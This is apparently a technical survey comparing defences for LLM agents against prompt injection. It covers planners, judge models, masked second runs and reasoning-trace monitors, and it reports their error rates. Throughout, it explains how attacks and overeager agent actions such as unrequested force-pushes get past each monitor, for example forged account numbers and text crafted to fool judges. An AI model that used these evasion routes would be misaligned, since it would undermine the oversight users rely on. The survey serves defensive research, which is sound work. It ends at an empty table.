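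PlanGuard's attack success rate of zero is the least informative result. InjecAgent has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so at least 45 of the attackers' tools are not used in any user's task, and checking tool names is enough to block them. The rate was also zero with PlanGuard's judge switched off. The judge mainly reduced false alarms, from 27% to 1% of harmless cases in one part of the suite and from 38% to 3% in the other.

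Gong and Deng argue that an attacker would struggle to fool the judge through a tool's arguments, because a field for a date or an amount would reject a sentence of instructions. But the body of an email would accept one, and they didn't test such an attack. The 72.8% figure overstates the danger to an ordinary agent, because they instructed theirs to obey any command in a tool result.

Progent's main test simulated a careless user by automatically approving every request for wider permissions. An attack success rate of 1.0% is impressive under those conditions, but it isn't evidence for the solver's guarantee, which had no effect when every expansion was approved. The low rate came from the sensible rules GPT-4o wrote. The first policy, without any updates, had already cut attack success to 2.5%.

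SIEVE's result on AgentLure is more useful because the attacks were harder to distinguish from the task. Liang and colleagues also had a model that knew SIEVE's full scoring formula rewrite each attack, which raised the attack success rate from 5.9% to 7.5%. The attacker had only one attempt and could change only the wording, so a persistent attacker might do better.

The code checks add almost no overhead, but the models that write and revise the plans add a lot. In an earlier version of the Progent paper, the agent took 4.5 seconds per task, the rule check took 0.002 seconds, and the models that wrote and updated the rules took almost nine seconds. DRIFT used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) as an undefended agent. SIEVE's checks used 4,833 of the 17,837 tokens in an average AgentLure task. PlanGuard adds a planning call and a judge call for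 each mismatch, but Gong and Deng didn't measure the overhead.

SIEVE saves some of this time by using its judge selectively. When Liang and colleagues sent every monitored call to the judge, an average task took 2.7 seconds rather than 2.1, and the agent completed no more tasks. But even the selective version consulted the judge about twice per task, for more than half of the monitored calls. On tasks like AgentLure's, code alone evidently can't check most monitored calls.

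### Fixed plans and plans that can change

A fixed plan blocks legitimate steps that only become clear partway through a task, but if an email can change the plan, its author can influence the rules.

Li and colleagues measured both effects by adding DRIFT's parts one at a time to an agent running GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo.

| Version | Task completion, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
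| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that the judge can extend | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Extendable plan, with planted instructions removed | 57.3% | 1.4% |
| Removal of planted instructions only | 61.5% | 9.0% |

The agent completed almost a third fewer tasks with the fixed plan than without it, and success fell sharply on tasks that needed three or more calls. Letting the judge extend the plan recovered about three-quarters of the loss but more than doubled the attack success rate. Also removing planted instructions brought that rate below the fixed plan's.

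This is good evidence that the dilemma is real, but somewhat weaker evidence that DRIFT resolves it. The final improvement comes from a filter that must recognise hostile text. When Li and colleagues tried two kinds of attack designed to get past the filter, attack success rose only to about 2%. They assumed the filter was the only part an attacker could target, but an attacker could also choose an action that the judge would accept as part of the task. Ma and colleagues later tuned attacks against DRIFT and more than doubled the success rate, though from a low base.

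Open-ended tasks remain difficult. On six AgentDojo tasks whose real instructions were in an email or file, the undefended agent completed 26%, DRIFT 18% and CaMeL none. On AgentDyn, a harder suite made up of such tasks, every defence Li and colleagues tested, including their own, performed poorly.

Progent lets its rules tighten freely but requires approval before they loosen. Experiments in the earlier version of the paper, where updates could loosen the rules without approval, show why approval matters. With GPT-4o writing the updates, completion of Slack tasks rose from 62% to 90%, and attack success fell because the updates also tightened rules that had been too broad. With four other models, including GPT-4o-mini, the updates barely improved completion and substantially raised attack success. Even with GPT-4o, planted instructions to loosen the rules raised attack success on banking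 tasks from 2.8% to 12.5%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also lists this loosening as a weakness of Progent.

Shi and colleagues prove that the solver blocks that route unless someone approves the change, but the proof doesn't show which changes to approve. Rejecting every expansion turns Progent into a fixed plan that can't finish Alice's list, and accepting every expansion removes the guarantee. A person could judge each case, and only 6% of updates on AgentDojo would have needed approval. But a user who approves without reading could still let the attack through.

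PlanGuard never adds a tool to its allowed set, so it would let an agent read a to-do list and then block most of the actions on it. Gong and Deng's results don't show how much work this would prevent, because InjecAgent scores agents on prepared inputs rather than on whole tasks.

SIEVE lets a model approve departures. In all 19 attacks that succeeded against it on AgentLure, the user had told the agent to carry out a task described in an outside source, and the attacker had replaced the description. In one case, the user asked the agent to follow the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting", which the attacker had changed to an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. The model approved the action because it had no genuine version of the event for comparison. Liang and colleagues point out that the user might not have spotted the change either.

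When SIEVE never updated its graph, attack success was about the same, and task completion under attack fell from 86% to 84%. But the judge could still approve calls that departed from the graph, so this doesn't show that fixed plans are nearly as good as updated ones.

*CapLite* (2026) lets the agent choose new reads as it goes, but the planner must commit to every call that changes something before the agent reads any result. Planted text can alter what the agent looks at and what it tells the user, but it can't add a payment or redirect one to an account the user didn't name. This protects a request that names its actions, but Alice's list would require writes that the planner couldn't foresee. *ActGuard* (2026) avoids long plans by having the agent predict which tools it might need next. The agent makes each prediction after reading the earlier results, so an injection in one of them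 could affect both the prediction and the call.

If the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, the document is effectively the plan. A planner that hasn't read the document can limit the kinds of action the agent may take, but it can't detect tampering with the text.

### The two invoices

For the request "Pay the plumber's invoice in Friday's email", a planner would produce a plan to search the mailbox, open the message and make one payment.

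In the easy case, the planted request to forward the user's files leads to a call that isn't in the plan. PlanGuard blocks the call outright, and Progent blocks it unless someone approves a new rule. DRIFT and SIEVE treat it as a departure from the plan and refer it to a judge, whose task is simple because forwarding files is unrelated to paying a plumber.

If the planted line asks for a second payment instead, the form of the plan matters more. A plain set of allowed calls doesn't limit how often the agent uses the payment tool, so PlanGuard must rely on its judge to detect the different account. DRIFT's sequence and SIEVE's graph contain only one payment, so a second one departs from the plan whatever its arguments.

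In the hard case, where only the account number is false, the agent makes the expected calls in the expected order, so only a check on the arguments could catch the fraud. Gong and Deng acknowledge that PlanGuard can't catch it, using a similar example, "Pay the bill in the email". PlanGuard's planner can confirm that the user wanted a payment, but it has no account number to compare with the one in the call. DRIFT's checklist could require that the number come from the email, but the attacker's number would pass because it is in the email.

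Progent's guarantee can also hold when the user's money goes to a thief. Under the published instructions, its rule-writing model should leave an argument unrestricted if the request gives no value for it, so the first policy would allow a payment to any account. After the agent opens the email, the model could reasonably limit payments to the account on the invoice. The solver would classify this as a narrowing, and Progent would adopt a rule that allows payments only to the thief. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that Progent checks a call's arguments but not where their data came from.

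SIEVE records a source for each argument, but that source may not be trustworthy. If the invoice is ordinary text, code can't check the account number, so the judge has to rate a payment that the task plainly needs. The result could be worse if the mail tool returns the account number as a separate field. The graph could link the payment to that field, and code would then approve the payment without consulting the judge because the attacker's number would match.

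If the plan instead required the account number to come from the user's saved payees, the number in the email would fail the comparison. SIEVE would still send the mismatch to its judge, which might accept the explanation that the plumber had changed banks. A mismatch in a payment's account number should stop the call until the user has checked the number with the plumber.

*CapLite* needs no list of payees because it requires the account number to exactly match one in the user's own request. If the request contains no account number, it asks the user to confirm. This gives her a chance to catch the forged invoice, but it also interrupts her for every genuine invoice whose account number she didn't type into her request.

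## Judging tool calls with a second model or a second run

When the plan isn't enough to determine whether a tool call is legitimate, DRIFT and SIEVE ask a judge model. Other systems use no plan and send every risky call to a judge. This saves the work of planning and lets an agent take sensible steps that no planner foresaw, but the protection depends on a model's judgment of whether each call fits the user's request.

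Ge's layered architecture, LGA, has a basic judge with this formula:

Verify(*a*, *T*) = J(ρ(*a*, *T*)) ∈ {ALLOW, BLOCK}

Here *T* is the user's task, *a* is the proposed call, ρ is a template that turns both into a prompt, and J is the judge model. Given this prompt, J checks whether the call is consistent with the task and outputs "ALLOW" or "BLOCK" with a one-sentence reason. Ordinary code then runs or blocks the call. For example, if the task is to read a project's configuration file and the call would post that file to an outside website, J should output "BLOCK".

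### What four judges read

LGA's judge receives only the task and the call, while the judge in *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) receives much more, including tool results. Task Shield uses a model to extract every instruction from each message in the conversation, then to score from 0 to 1 how much each instruction or tool call contributes to each of the user's tasks. A step that the task requires scores 1, and a step such as checking which meeting rooms are free when the user wants to book one scores a little less.

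Task Shield adds up a call's scores and blocks the call only if the total is zero. This rule is lenient because a faint connection to any one of the user's tasks is enough, so a bad call has more chances to pass when the user asks for more things. After blocking a call, Task Shield reminds the agent of the user's tasks and lets it try again.

Google Chrome's agent can shop and fill in forms, and its judge receives much less information. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes this judge, the User Alignment Critic, as a separate model that approves or vetoes each action the agent proposes. It receives the user's goal and metadata about the action, but no unfiltered web content. After a veto, the agent revises its plan, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the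 same restriction on the critic's input. Neither post gives error rates for the critic.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an optional "auto mode" in which a judge replaces most requests for the user's approval. The judge reads everything the user has written and every tool call the agent has made. Software removes tool results from the judge's input, along with the agent's explanations, which might otherwise persuade the judge.

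| Judge | From the user | From the agent | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Extracted tasks and the conversation | Proposed call, earlier calls and messages | Yes |
| LGA | Task description | Proposed call | No |
| Chrome's critic | Stated goal | Metadata about the proposed action | No |
| Auto mode | All messages | Proposed and earlier calls | No |

### Why three of them hide tool results

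Text that an attacker plants in a web page to influence the agent could also influence a judge that reads it. For example, if a file tells the agent to post the user's passwords to a website "for validation", a judge that reads the file might accept that explanation. If the judge reads only the user's request and the tool call, it doesn't see the explanation but can still recognise that the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere.

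The protection is incomplete because an agent can copy an attacker's words into a call. An email body or a script's comments may contain text from a hostile page, and the judge has to read them to know what the call does. Parker claims only that web content can't poison Chrome's critic "directly".

When the results are hidden, the judge also can't check where a detail came from. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tries to cancel "job abc123" when the user never mentioned that name. The agent may have found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up, and the judge can't tell which. Similarly, if the user asks the agent to follow a project's installation guide, the judge can't check whether a command is in the guide.

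Anthropic accepted this drawback after testing alternatives. When the judge also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse on a set of overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read. It missed the fewest bad actions when it received only tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Task Shield shows that a judge can read tool results and still stop ordinary attacks. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and judge, it cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. Task completion rose from 50% to 70% under that attack and from 69% to 73% with no attack. Banking was the weakest setting, with 6.3% of attacks succeeding. But the planted texts addressed the agent and were not designed to fool the judge, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack might succeed.

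The agent still has to read tool results, even when its judge does not. Claude Code therefore scans each result first and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack. To succeed, an attacker has to get past this scan and persuade the agent to take an action that the judge will accept without having read the planted text.

### How auto mode decides

Sending every call to a judge would be slow and expensive, so auto mode sorts calls into three tiers:

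1. **Safe tools and user settings.** Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. So do calls that the user's settings already allow. Auto mode suspends any setting that would permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because the most dangerous calls would then never reach the judge.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change files in the project folder without a check, since the user can review the edits through version control.
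3. **Everything else.** The judge reviews shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere and the creation of subagents (helper agents that take on part of the task).

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews the first one's requests to go beyond its sandbox. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves about 99% of these requests. It is hard to judge the reviewer's accuracy from that figure, because most of the requests may well be harmless.

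Auto mode's judge, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it in March 2026, works in two stages. The model first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block the call if in doubt. Most calls pass this stage and run at once. If the model blocks a call, it gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer replaces the first.

The instructions tell the judge to consider what a command would actually do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge has to evaluate the script's contents. It first compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside. It then looks for a listed exception, such as installing software the project already requires, and finally considers whether the user authorised the action.

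When auto mode blocks a tool call, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer method and not to work around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is present, the program ends.

Subagents need an extra check because their instructions come from the main agent, and the judge watching a subagent would mistake those instructions for the user's. An overeager main agent could then authorise anything by delegating it. Auto mode therefore judges the task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. It also reviews the subagent's actions when the work comes back, in case hostile content took control of the subagent while it ran.

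### Auto mode's errors

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| Version | Legitimate calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
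| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through roughly one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. This tradeoff is probably sensible for a coding assistant, since users would soon turn off a tool that blocked one call in twelve. An operator who faces greater harm from a missed action might prefer the first stage alone.

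The 17% miss rate matters most for ordinary use, but it is the least certain of these figures. It is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

Retries could raise the risk above the miss rate for a single call. If each bad attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent that made three different attempts would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real figure should be lower, because a judge that blocks one attempt will probably block similar ones.

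In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The judge treated the request as permission, although tidying a proposal doesn't obviously include erasing history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewriting the judge's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

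A vague request that misleads the agent may mislead the judge too, especially when both models come from the same company.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks with deliberately ambiguous authorisation. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test covered 128 scenarios and found a false-negative rate of 81%. The scenarios concentrated on the kind of request that the judge handles worst, which helps explain the gap between 17% and 81%. Many of the risky changes were also edits to project files, which never reach the judge. These edits count against auto mode as a whole but don't measure the judge's accuracy. They also weaken the case for exempting such edits, since version control helps only if someone reviews the change before it does harm.

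Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for people who had turned off all permission checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Even so, it announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans, after a study in which the judge caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did.

### Apollo's attacks and the judge's missing context

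Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the judge, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had withheld. The judge's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

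Anthropic had studied some of these attacks while making the changes, so the attacks it never saw are better evidence. Among those, the new judge caught about half of the attacks the old judge had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old judge had caught. If the old judge had also missed 12% of this set, the new one would miss about 8%, so the improvement seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not an estimate for real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic didn't report whether the new judge also blocked more legitimate calls.

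The main change was to give the judge more facts about the agent's environment. The judge now receives information about whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code there, and about any unsaved work that a command could discard before the agent runs it. Because software collects these facts, they restore some of the context the judge lost when Anthropic removed tool results, without exposing it to the full text of web pages and files.

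Anthropic also stopped letting the judge decide some questions of consent. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is now a "hard deny", which the judge is never supposed to approve, whatever the user has said. A user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This rule avoids the typical miss because the judge no longer has to work out how far the user's permission extends. It suits leaks better than deletions because users often ask for deletions.

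### Five models as LGA's judge

Ge compared judges on 1,081 tool calls: 504 legitimate calls, 457 that came from planted instructions or poisoned documents, and 120 to malicious plugins. GPT-4o-mini generated the calls in Chinese and then translated them into English. The table leaves out the plugin calls. Each pair of numbers gives the Chinese result, then the English one. The last two rows show two models together, blocking a call only if both flag it.

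| Judge | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls blocked | Median delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.8% / 94.3% | 27.5% / 29.2% | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% / 97.8% | 37.5% / 37.7% | 0.6 / 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% / 95.0% | 34.1% / 23.7% | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2% / 98.5% | 9.7% / 20.1% | 0.9 / 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% / 95.4% | 3.2% / 12.3% | 1.0 / 1.1 |
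| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% / 92.6% | 1.9% / 6.7% | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 95.6% / 94.7% | 6.0% / 9.7% | 2.7 / 3.0 |

All five models caught at least 93% of the malicious calls, so they differ mainly in how many legitimate calls they wrongly blocked. Llama-3.1-8B had an excellent detection rate but also blocked more than a third of the legitimate calls. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate on legitimate calls, but it runs on OpenAI's servers, and some organisations can't send their data there. The other four ran on a single graphics card.

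Some of the delay is easy to avoid. When Ge limited Qwen3.5-9B's answers to 10 tokens instead of 50, the median delay on the Chinese calls fell from 2.0 to 0.3 seconds. The share of malicious calls caught barely changed. A much smaller kind of model, which scores whether one sentence follows from another, was also quick but caught less than 10% of malicious calls.

Malicious plugins were harder to detect. GPT-4o-mini caught 75% of these calls in Chinese and 94% in English. Such a call is partly consistent with the task because it does what the user asked, but it also does something covert, such as sending a copy of the documents it summarises to an outside address. A sandbox that blocks the outside address would be more reliable.

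These catch rates probably overstate how well the judges detect attacks. Many of the sample attacks are blatant. In one, a request to summarise meeting notes leads to a command to download and run code from "evil.com". GPT-4o-mini also wrote the samples it judged. Ge points out that an unrelated model, Qwen3.5-9B, caught about as many attacks, which suggests that familiarity with the samples didn't raise GPT-4o-mini's catch rate much. Familiarity may still have helped GPT-4o-mini recognise the legitimate calls it had written.

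Ge assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the judge and excluded adaptive attacks. In a side test with 30 hand-written samples designed to evade detection, GPT-4o-mini caught 50%, and Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2.5-14B each caught 63%. Samples that claimed authority were the hardest, with catch rates of 30% to 50%. Thirty samples are too few for a precise rate, but the drop is large, and nobody had tuned these samples against a particular judge. Hiding tool results from the judge evidently doesn't prevent this kind of deception, since LGA's judge doesn't read them.

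The models in Ge's test are small or old. In *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*, El Helou, Ryder and colleagues (2026) tested four stronger models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. In their system, a model first condenses the conversation into a task, and the judge then decides whether the requested tool suits that task. When the task came as a single explicit statement, the judges allowed 2% to 8% of unsuitable tools and blocked at most 2% of suitable ones.

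Longer conversations were harder to judge. In one set, the assistant had secret orders to use an unsuitable tool while appearing helpful, and it steered the conversation towards that tool. The judges allowed 10% to 20% of unsuitable tools and blocked 1% to 7% of suitable ones. Better models therefore help a great deal when the request is clear, but less when they have to infer it from a conversation that the agent helped to shape. The judges were also tested only on each tool's name and description, so the tests did not measure whether they catch wrong arguments.

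### Rare attacks and false alarms

Roughly half of the calls in Ge's test were malicious, which is far more than in ordinary use. Suppose instead that 1% are. The share of blocks that are correct is then

(catch rate × 0.01) ÷ (catch rate × 0.01 + false-positive rate × 0.99)

GPT-4o-mini caught 93.0% of malicious calls in Chinese and blocked 3.2% of legitimate ones. If 100 out of 10,000 calls were malicious, it would block 93 of them and about 317 of the 9,900 legitimate calls. About 23% of its blocks (93 of about 410) would be correct.

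In one passage, Ge's paper attributes this 22.7% result to the best local judge, but its table lists the figure for GPT-4o-mini, a cloud model. The best local model, Qwen2.5-14B, scores 9.3%. An organisation that keeps its data in-house would therefore face about ten false alarms for every correct block, rather than three. With Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-4o-mini combined, about 33% of blocks would be correct.

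Auto mode's lower false-positive rate makes a much larger share of its blocks correct. If it caught 83% of harmful calls and blocked 0.4% of legitimate ones, about 68% of its blocks would be correct when 1% of calls were harmful. If only one call in 10,000 were harmful, that share would drop to about 17%, which is a good reason to return blocks to the agent before involving a person.

In a task with 200 independent legitimate calls, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 55% at auto mode's 0.4% false-positive rate and more than 99% at GPT-4o-mini's 3.2%. Real errors probably cluster, since a judge that wrongly blocks a command once will tend to block it again in the same project. Some sessions would then have several wrongful blocks, while many would have none.

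Because auto mode lets the agent try another approach, a wrongful block usually adds one step. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, correct or not. This level of disruption is tolerable, but the figure doesn't show how often the agent finished the work afterwards.

### MELON and the masked second run

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it attempts the same action, rather than asking a model for its opinion. An action that comes from a planted instruction should appear in both runs, because the instruction is still in the tool results, while an action that serves the user should depend on what the user asked.

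The method works as follows at each step:

1. The agent proposes its next tool call in the normal way, and the system holds the call.
2. The system collects all the tool results so far and replaces the user's request with a neutral one, which asks the model to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it.
3. The same model responds to this masked version, and the system stores any tool calls it makes.
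4. The system converts the held call and all the stored calls into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It stops the agent if the held call and any stored call have a similarity above 0.8.

The system keeps calls from earlier steps because the masked run often acts on the attacker's instruction before the real agent does. The masked run has no user task to work on, while the real agent may finish part of its task first. The system also ignores details that can vary between runs. For an email, it compares only the recipients, and for a payment, only the recipient and the amount.

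On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 51% to 1%. Task completion without an attack fell from 80% to 68%, though repeating the user's request after each tool result raised it to 76%. The second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls but adds little delay, since both runs can happen at the same time.

MELON wrongly stopped nine of the 97 legitimate tasks, or 9.3%. This rate is per task, so it isn't comparable with the per-call rates for auto mode and LGA. In all nine cases, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. The agent would have taken the same actions without the user's request, because the source contained the instructions. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks, not errors. They have a point about the risk, but the user did ask for the work,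 and MELON can't distinguish the user's to-do list from an attacker's.

Of 66 attacks that got past MELON across three models, 73% involved no tool call and achieved their goal through the agent's reply, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive. In another 15%, the real run reused information it already had, while the masked run fetched it again, so their tool calls didn't match.

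An overeager action would also get through, since it usually stems from the user's request and would not occur if the request were removed. An attacker could try to evade the check in the same way by writing an instruction that takes effect only when the user's request is present.

The paper's full title calls the defence "provable". The proof concerns a version that uses *n* different neutral prompts and averages the resulting similarity scores. If harmless calls have an average score μ below the threshold θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most

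exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²)

With 100 prompts, a threshold of 0.5 and an average score of 0.3, the bound on the false-alarm rate is about 0.03%. A matching bound covers missed attacks. Both assume that the runs make independent errors, but a hundred runs of one model on the same text will tend to make the same mistakes. The main experiments used a single neutral prompt, so the bounds don't explain their results.

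### The forged invoice

If the plumber's email contains an instruction to forward the user's files, any of these judges should block the call because nothing in the user's request supports it. A planted request for a second payment is harder for LGA's judge to catch, because it evaluates each call separately and has no record of the first payment. Auto mode's judge receives the earlier calls, so it could detect the second payment.

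In the hard case, only the account number is false. LGA's judge would see a request to pay the plumber's invoice and a call that pays £180 to some account. It couldn't tell a genuine call from a forged one, because they differ only in the account number and it doesn't know which account is the plumber's. It could block every forgery only by also blocking every genuine payment. However capable the model is, its false-negative and false-positive rates for these payments add up to 100%.

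Chrome's critic has the same problem, though Chrome's agent is also designed to pause before a payment and involve the user. Auto mode's judge would have a reason to object, because Anthropic's instructions treat details the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, but it would object to the genuine invoice for the same reason.

Task Shield's judge can read the email, which may help the forger. Its instructions include a warning that information from tools may not be trustworthy, but also a direction to fill in missing details from the conversation. The account number in the call matches the one in the email, so the payment looks like exactly what the task requires.

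Whether MELON blocks a payment depends on how the invoice is worded. One of its nine false alarms was the AgentDojo task in which a user asks the agent to pay a bill. The bill included a sentence asking the reader to transfer the money to a given account, so the masked run tried to pay it too, and MELON stopped the agent. It would also stop the agent from paying a forged invoice with such a sentence. If the forger lists only the amount and the account number, the masked run has no instruction to follow and will probably summarise the bill, so the real agent's payment would go through.

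*Trident* (2026) describes almost the same fraud, in which a caterer's email announces new bank details. Its solution is to take the account number from the company's own vendor records, which serve the same purpose as a list of saved payees. Software could also show a judge the plumber's saved number, but ordinary code can compare two numbers faster and without error.

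## Comparing an agent's reasoning with its actions

A judge that reads only the request and the tool call can't determine why the agent made the call. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can reveal a purpose that the call doesn't show. FASA's version of reasoning–action correlation, from Ying and colleagues, compares the purpose inferred from the trace with what the computer does. In their example, an agent reasons about summarising a file while the system opens a network connection.

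The design amounts to a simple rule. Let *p* be the purpose inferred from the trace, *s* the recorded system activity, and D(*p*, *s*) a score for how badly they disagree. The system intervenes if

D(*p*, *s*) > θ

where θ is the largest disagreement it tolerates. FASA defines neither D nor θ, and even its own example shows that they are hard to set. An agent that uses a cloud-hosted model has to open a network connection to summarise anything, so D would have to reflect where the connection goes and what it carries.

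### Three different comparisons

Systems that monitor an agent's reasoning may make any of three comparisons, and each catches a different problem:

- Comparing the reasoning with the user's goal can catch an agent that openly decides to follow a planted instruction.
- Comparing the reasoning with the tool call can catch an agent that decides to archive an email and then deletes it.
- Comparing the tool call with file, process and network activity can catch a document converter that also reads the user's saved passwords.

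FASA compares the agent's reasoning with its system activity but leaves out the user's goal, which is a large gap. Suppose the plumber's email tells the agent to forward the user's files, and the agent reasons that it should because the email asks for it, then forwards them. The reasoning and the action agree, so only a comparison with the user's request would expose the theft. Most overeager actions would pass for the same reason, since an agent that decides to delete some old branches and then deletes them has acted consistently with its reasoning.

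The design is better suited to the dishonest converter. The user wants a conversion, the agent intends one and calls the right tool, so a judge has no reason to flag the call. The theft shows up only in the system activity. A strict sandbox could also prevent it, but someone would have to know in advance which files and addresses the converter needs.

### How AgentSight links reasoning to system activity

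The closest published match to FASA's check comes from Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*. Their tool observes an agent from outside, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. It relies on eBPF, a technology for running small, verified programs inside the operating system's kernel. AgentSight works in four steps:

1. It captures the trace. An agent's traffic with its model is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads the text inside the agent's own encryption library, where it is still in the clear. This yields the prompts and the model's replies.
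2. It records system events. Probes in the kernel log new processes, opened files and network connections, and a filter discards events from programs that neither the agent nor its descendants started.
3. It attributes the events to a reply. AgentSight checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply reappears in the event.
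4. It scores the result. A second model receives the combined record, with instructions to act as a security analyst, and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

These clues do not always establish what caused an event, although Zheng and colleagues say they do so "definitively." Two events can happen close together by coincidence, and the timing is ambiguous when an agent runs several commands at once. Kernel events also reveal little about what an agent does on other people's computers. If an agent pays a bill through a bank's website, the kernel records a connection to the bank but not the payee.

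In the one injection test, the team asked an agent to download and build a software project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page where a hidden instruction presented a command as a necessary build step. The command sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the record a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal.

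This shows that the analysis can work on a real chain of events. A single attack can't establish a detection rate, and the false-positive rate is unknown because the team didn't report running the analysis on harmless sessions. The reasoning trace may also have contributed little to the detection. Anyone who knows that building software doesn't require uploading a list of accounts could have spotted the problem from the user's request and the commands alone. Repeating the analysis without the reasoning would help test this.

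AgentSight also did not stop anything in this test. The record it analysed already included the upload. The tool stays fast because the second model works in the background while the agent continues. Across three coding tasks, each run three times with and without it, AgentSight increased the running time by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average. Holding each action until the second model has finished its analysis would make a system much slower, but FASA's design needs something like that to prevent harm rather than report it.

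### AlignmentCheck and AgentTracer

AlignmentCheck compares an agent's reasoning and actions with the user's goal. It is part of LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source defences. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report in *LlamaFirewall* that Meta uses the set in production, but they call AlignmentCheck "still experimental". According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* page, a model given a few worked examples audits the whole record of the agent's run as it happens, for signs that the agent has abandoned the user's objective.

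*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that AlignmentCheck, with Llama 4 Maverick as the auditor, detected 83% of attacks in a private dataset and had a false-positive rate of 2.5%. At those rates, about a quarter of its alarms would be correct if 1% of ordinary runs contained an attack. In the test by Copty and colleagues, 96% of its alarms were correct. This much higher figure is consistent with the estimate because nearly a quarter of the runs in that test contained a successful attack.

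On AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.7%. That result is for all its defences together, including a filter for hostile text, so it doesn't show how much AlignmentCheck contributed. AlignmentCheck uses the objective in the user's first prompt, so a user who changes her objective partway through could trigger an alarm.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses reasoning traces to investigate an attack after it happens. In one example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. Text on the release page makes the agent register the attacker's access key, read the user's mail, verify an account and then clear its memory. The agent makes these calls between legitimate ones. Some take no arguments, so an investigator can't connect them by following data from call to call.

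AgentTracer uses the agent's reasoning to link each operation to what led the agent to choose it, and keeps a link only if a successful tool call in the log supports it. It then compares the calls with the action, target and any constraints in the user's request. To trace an attack, it works backwards from a suspicious event, such as cleared memory, to the text that started it.

Yao and colleagues mixed logs of successful attacks with 9,000 harmless tool calls. AgentTracer identified the call that brought in the hostile text in 94% of cases and reconstructed attack chains with 94% precision. These are good results for an investigator, but they don't measure detection, because each investigation starts with an event that someone has already found suspicious.

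| System | What it compares | Detection | False positives | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
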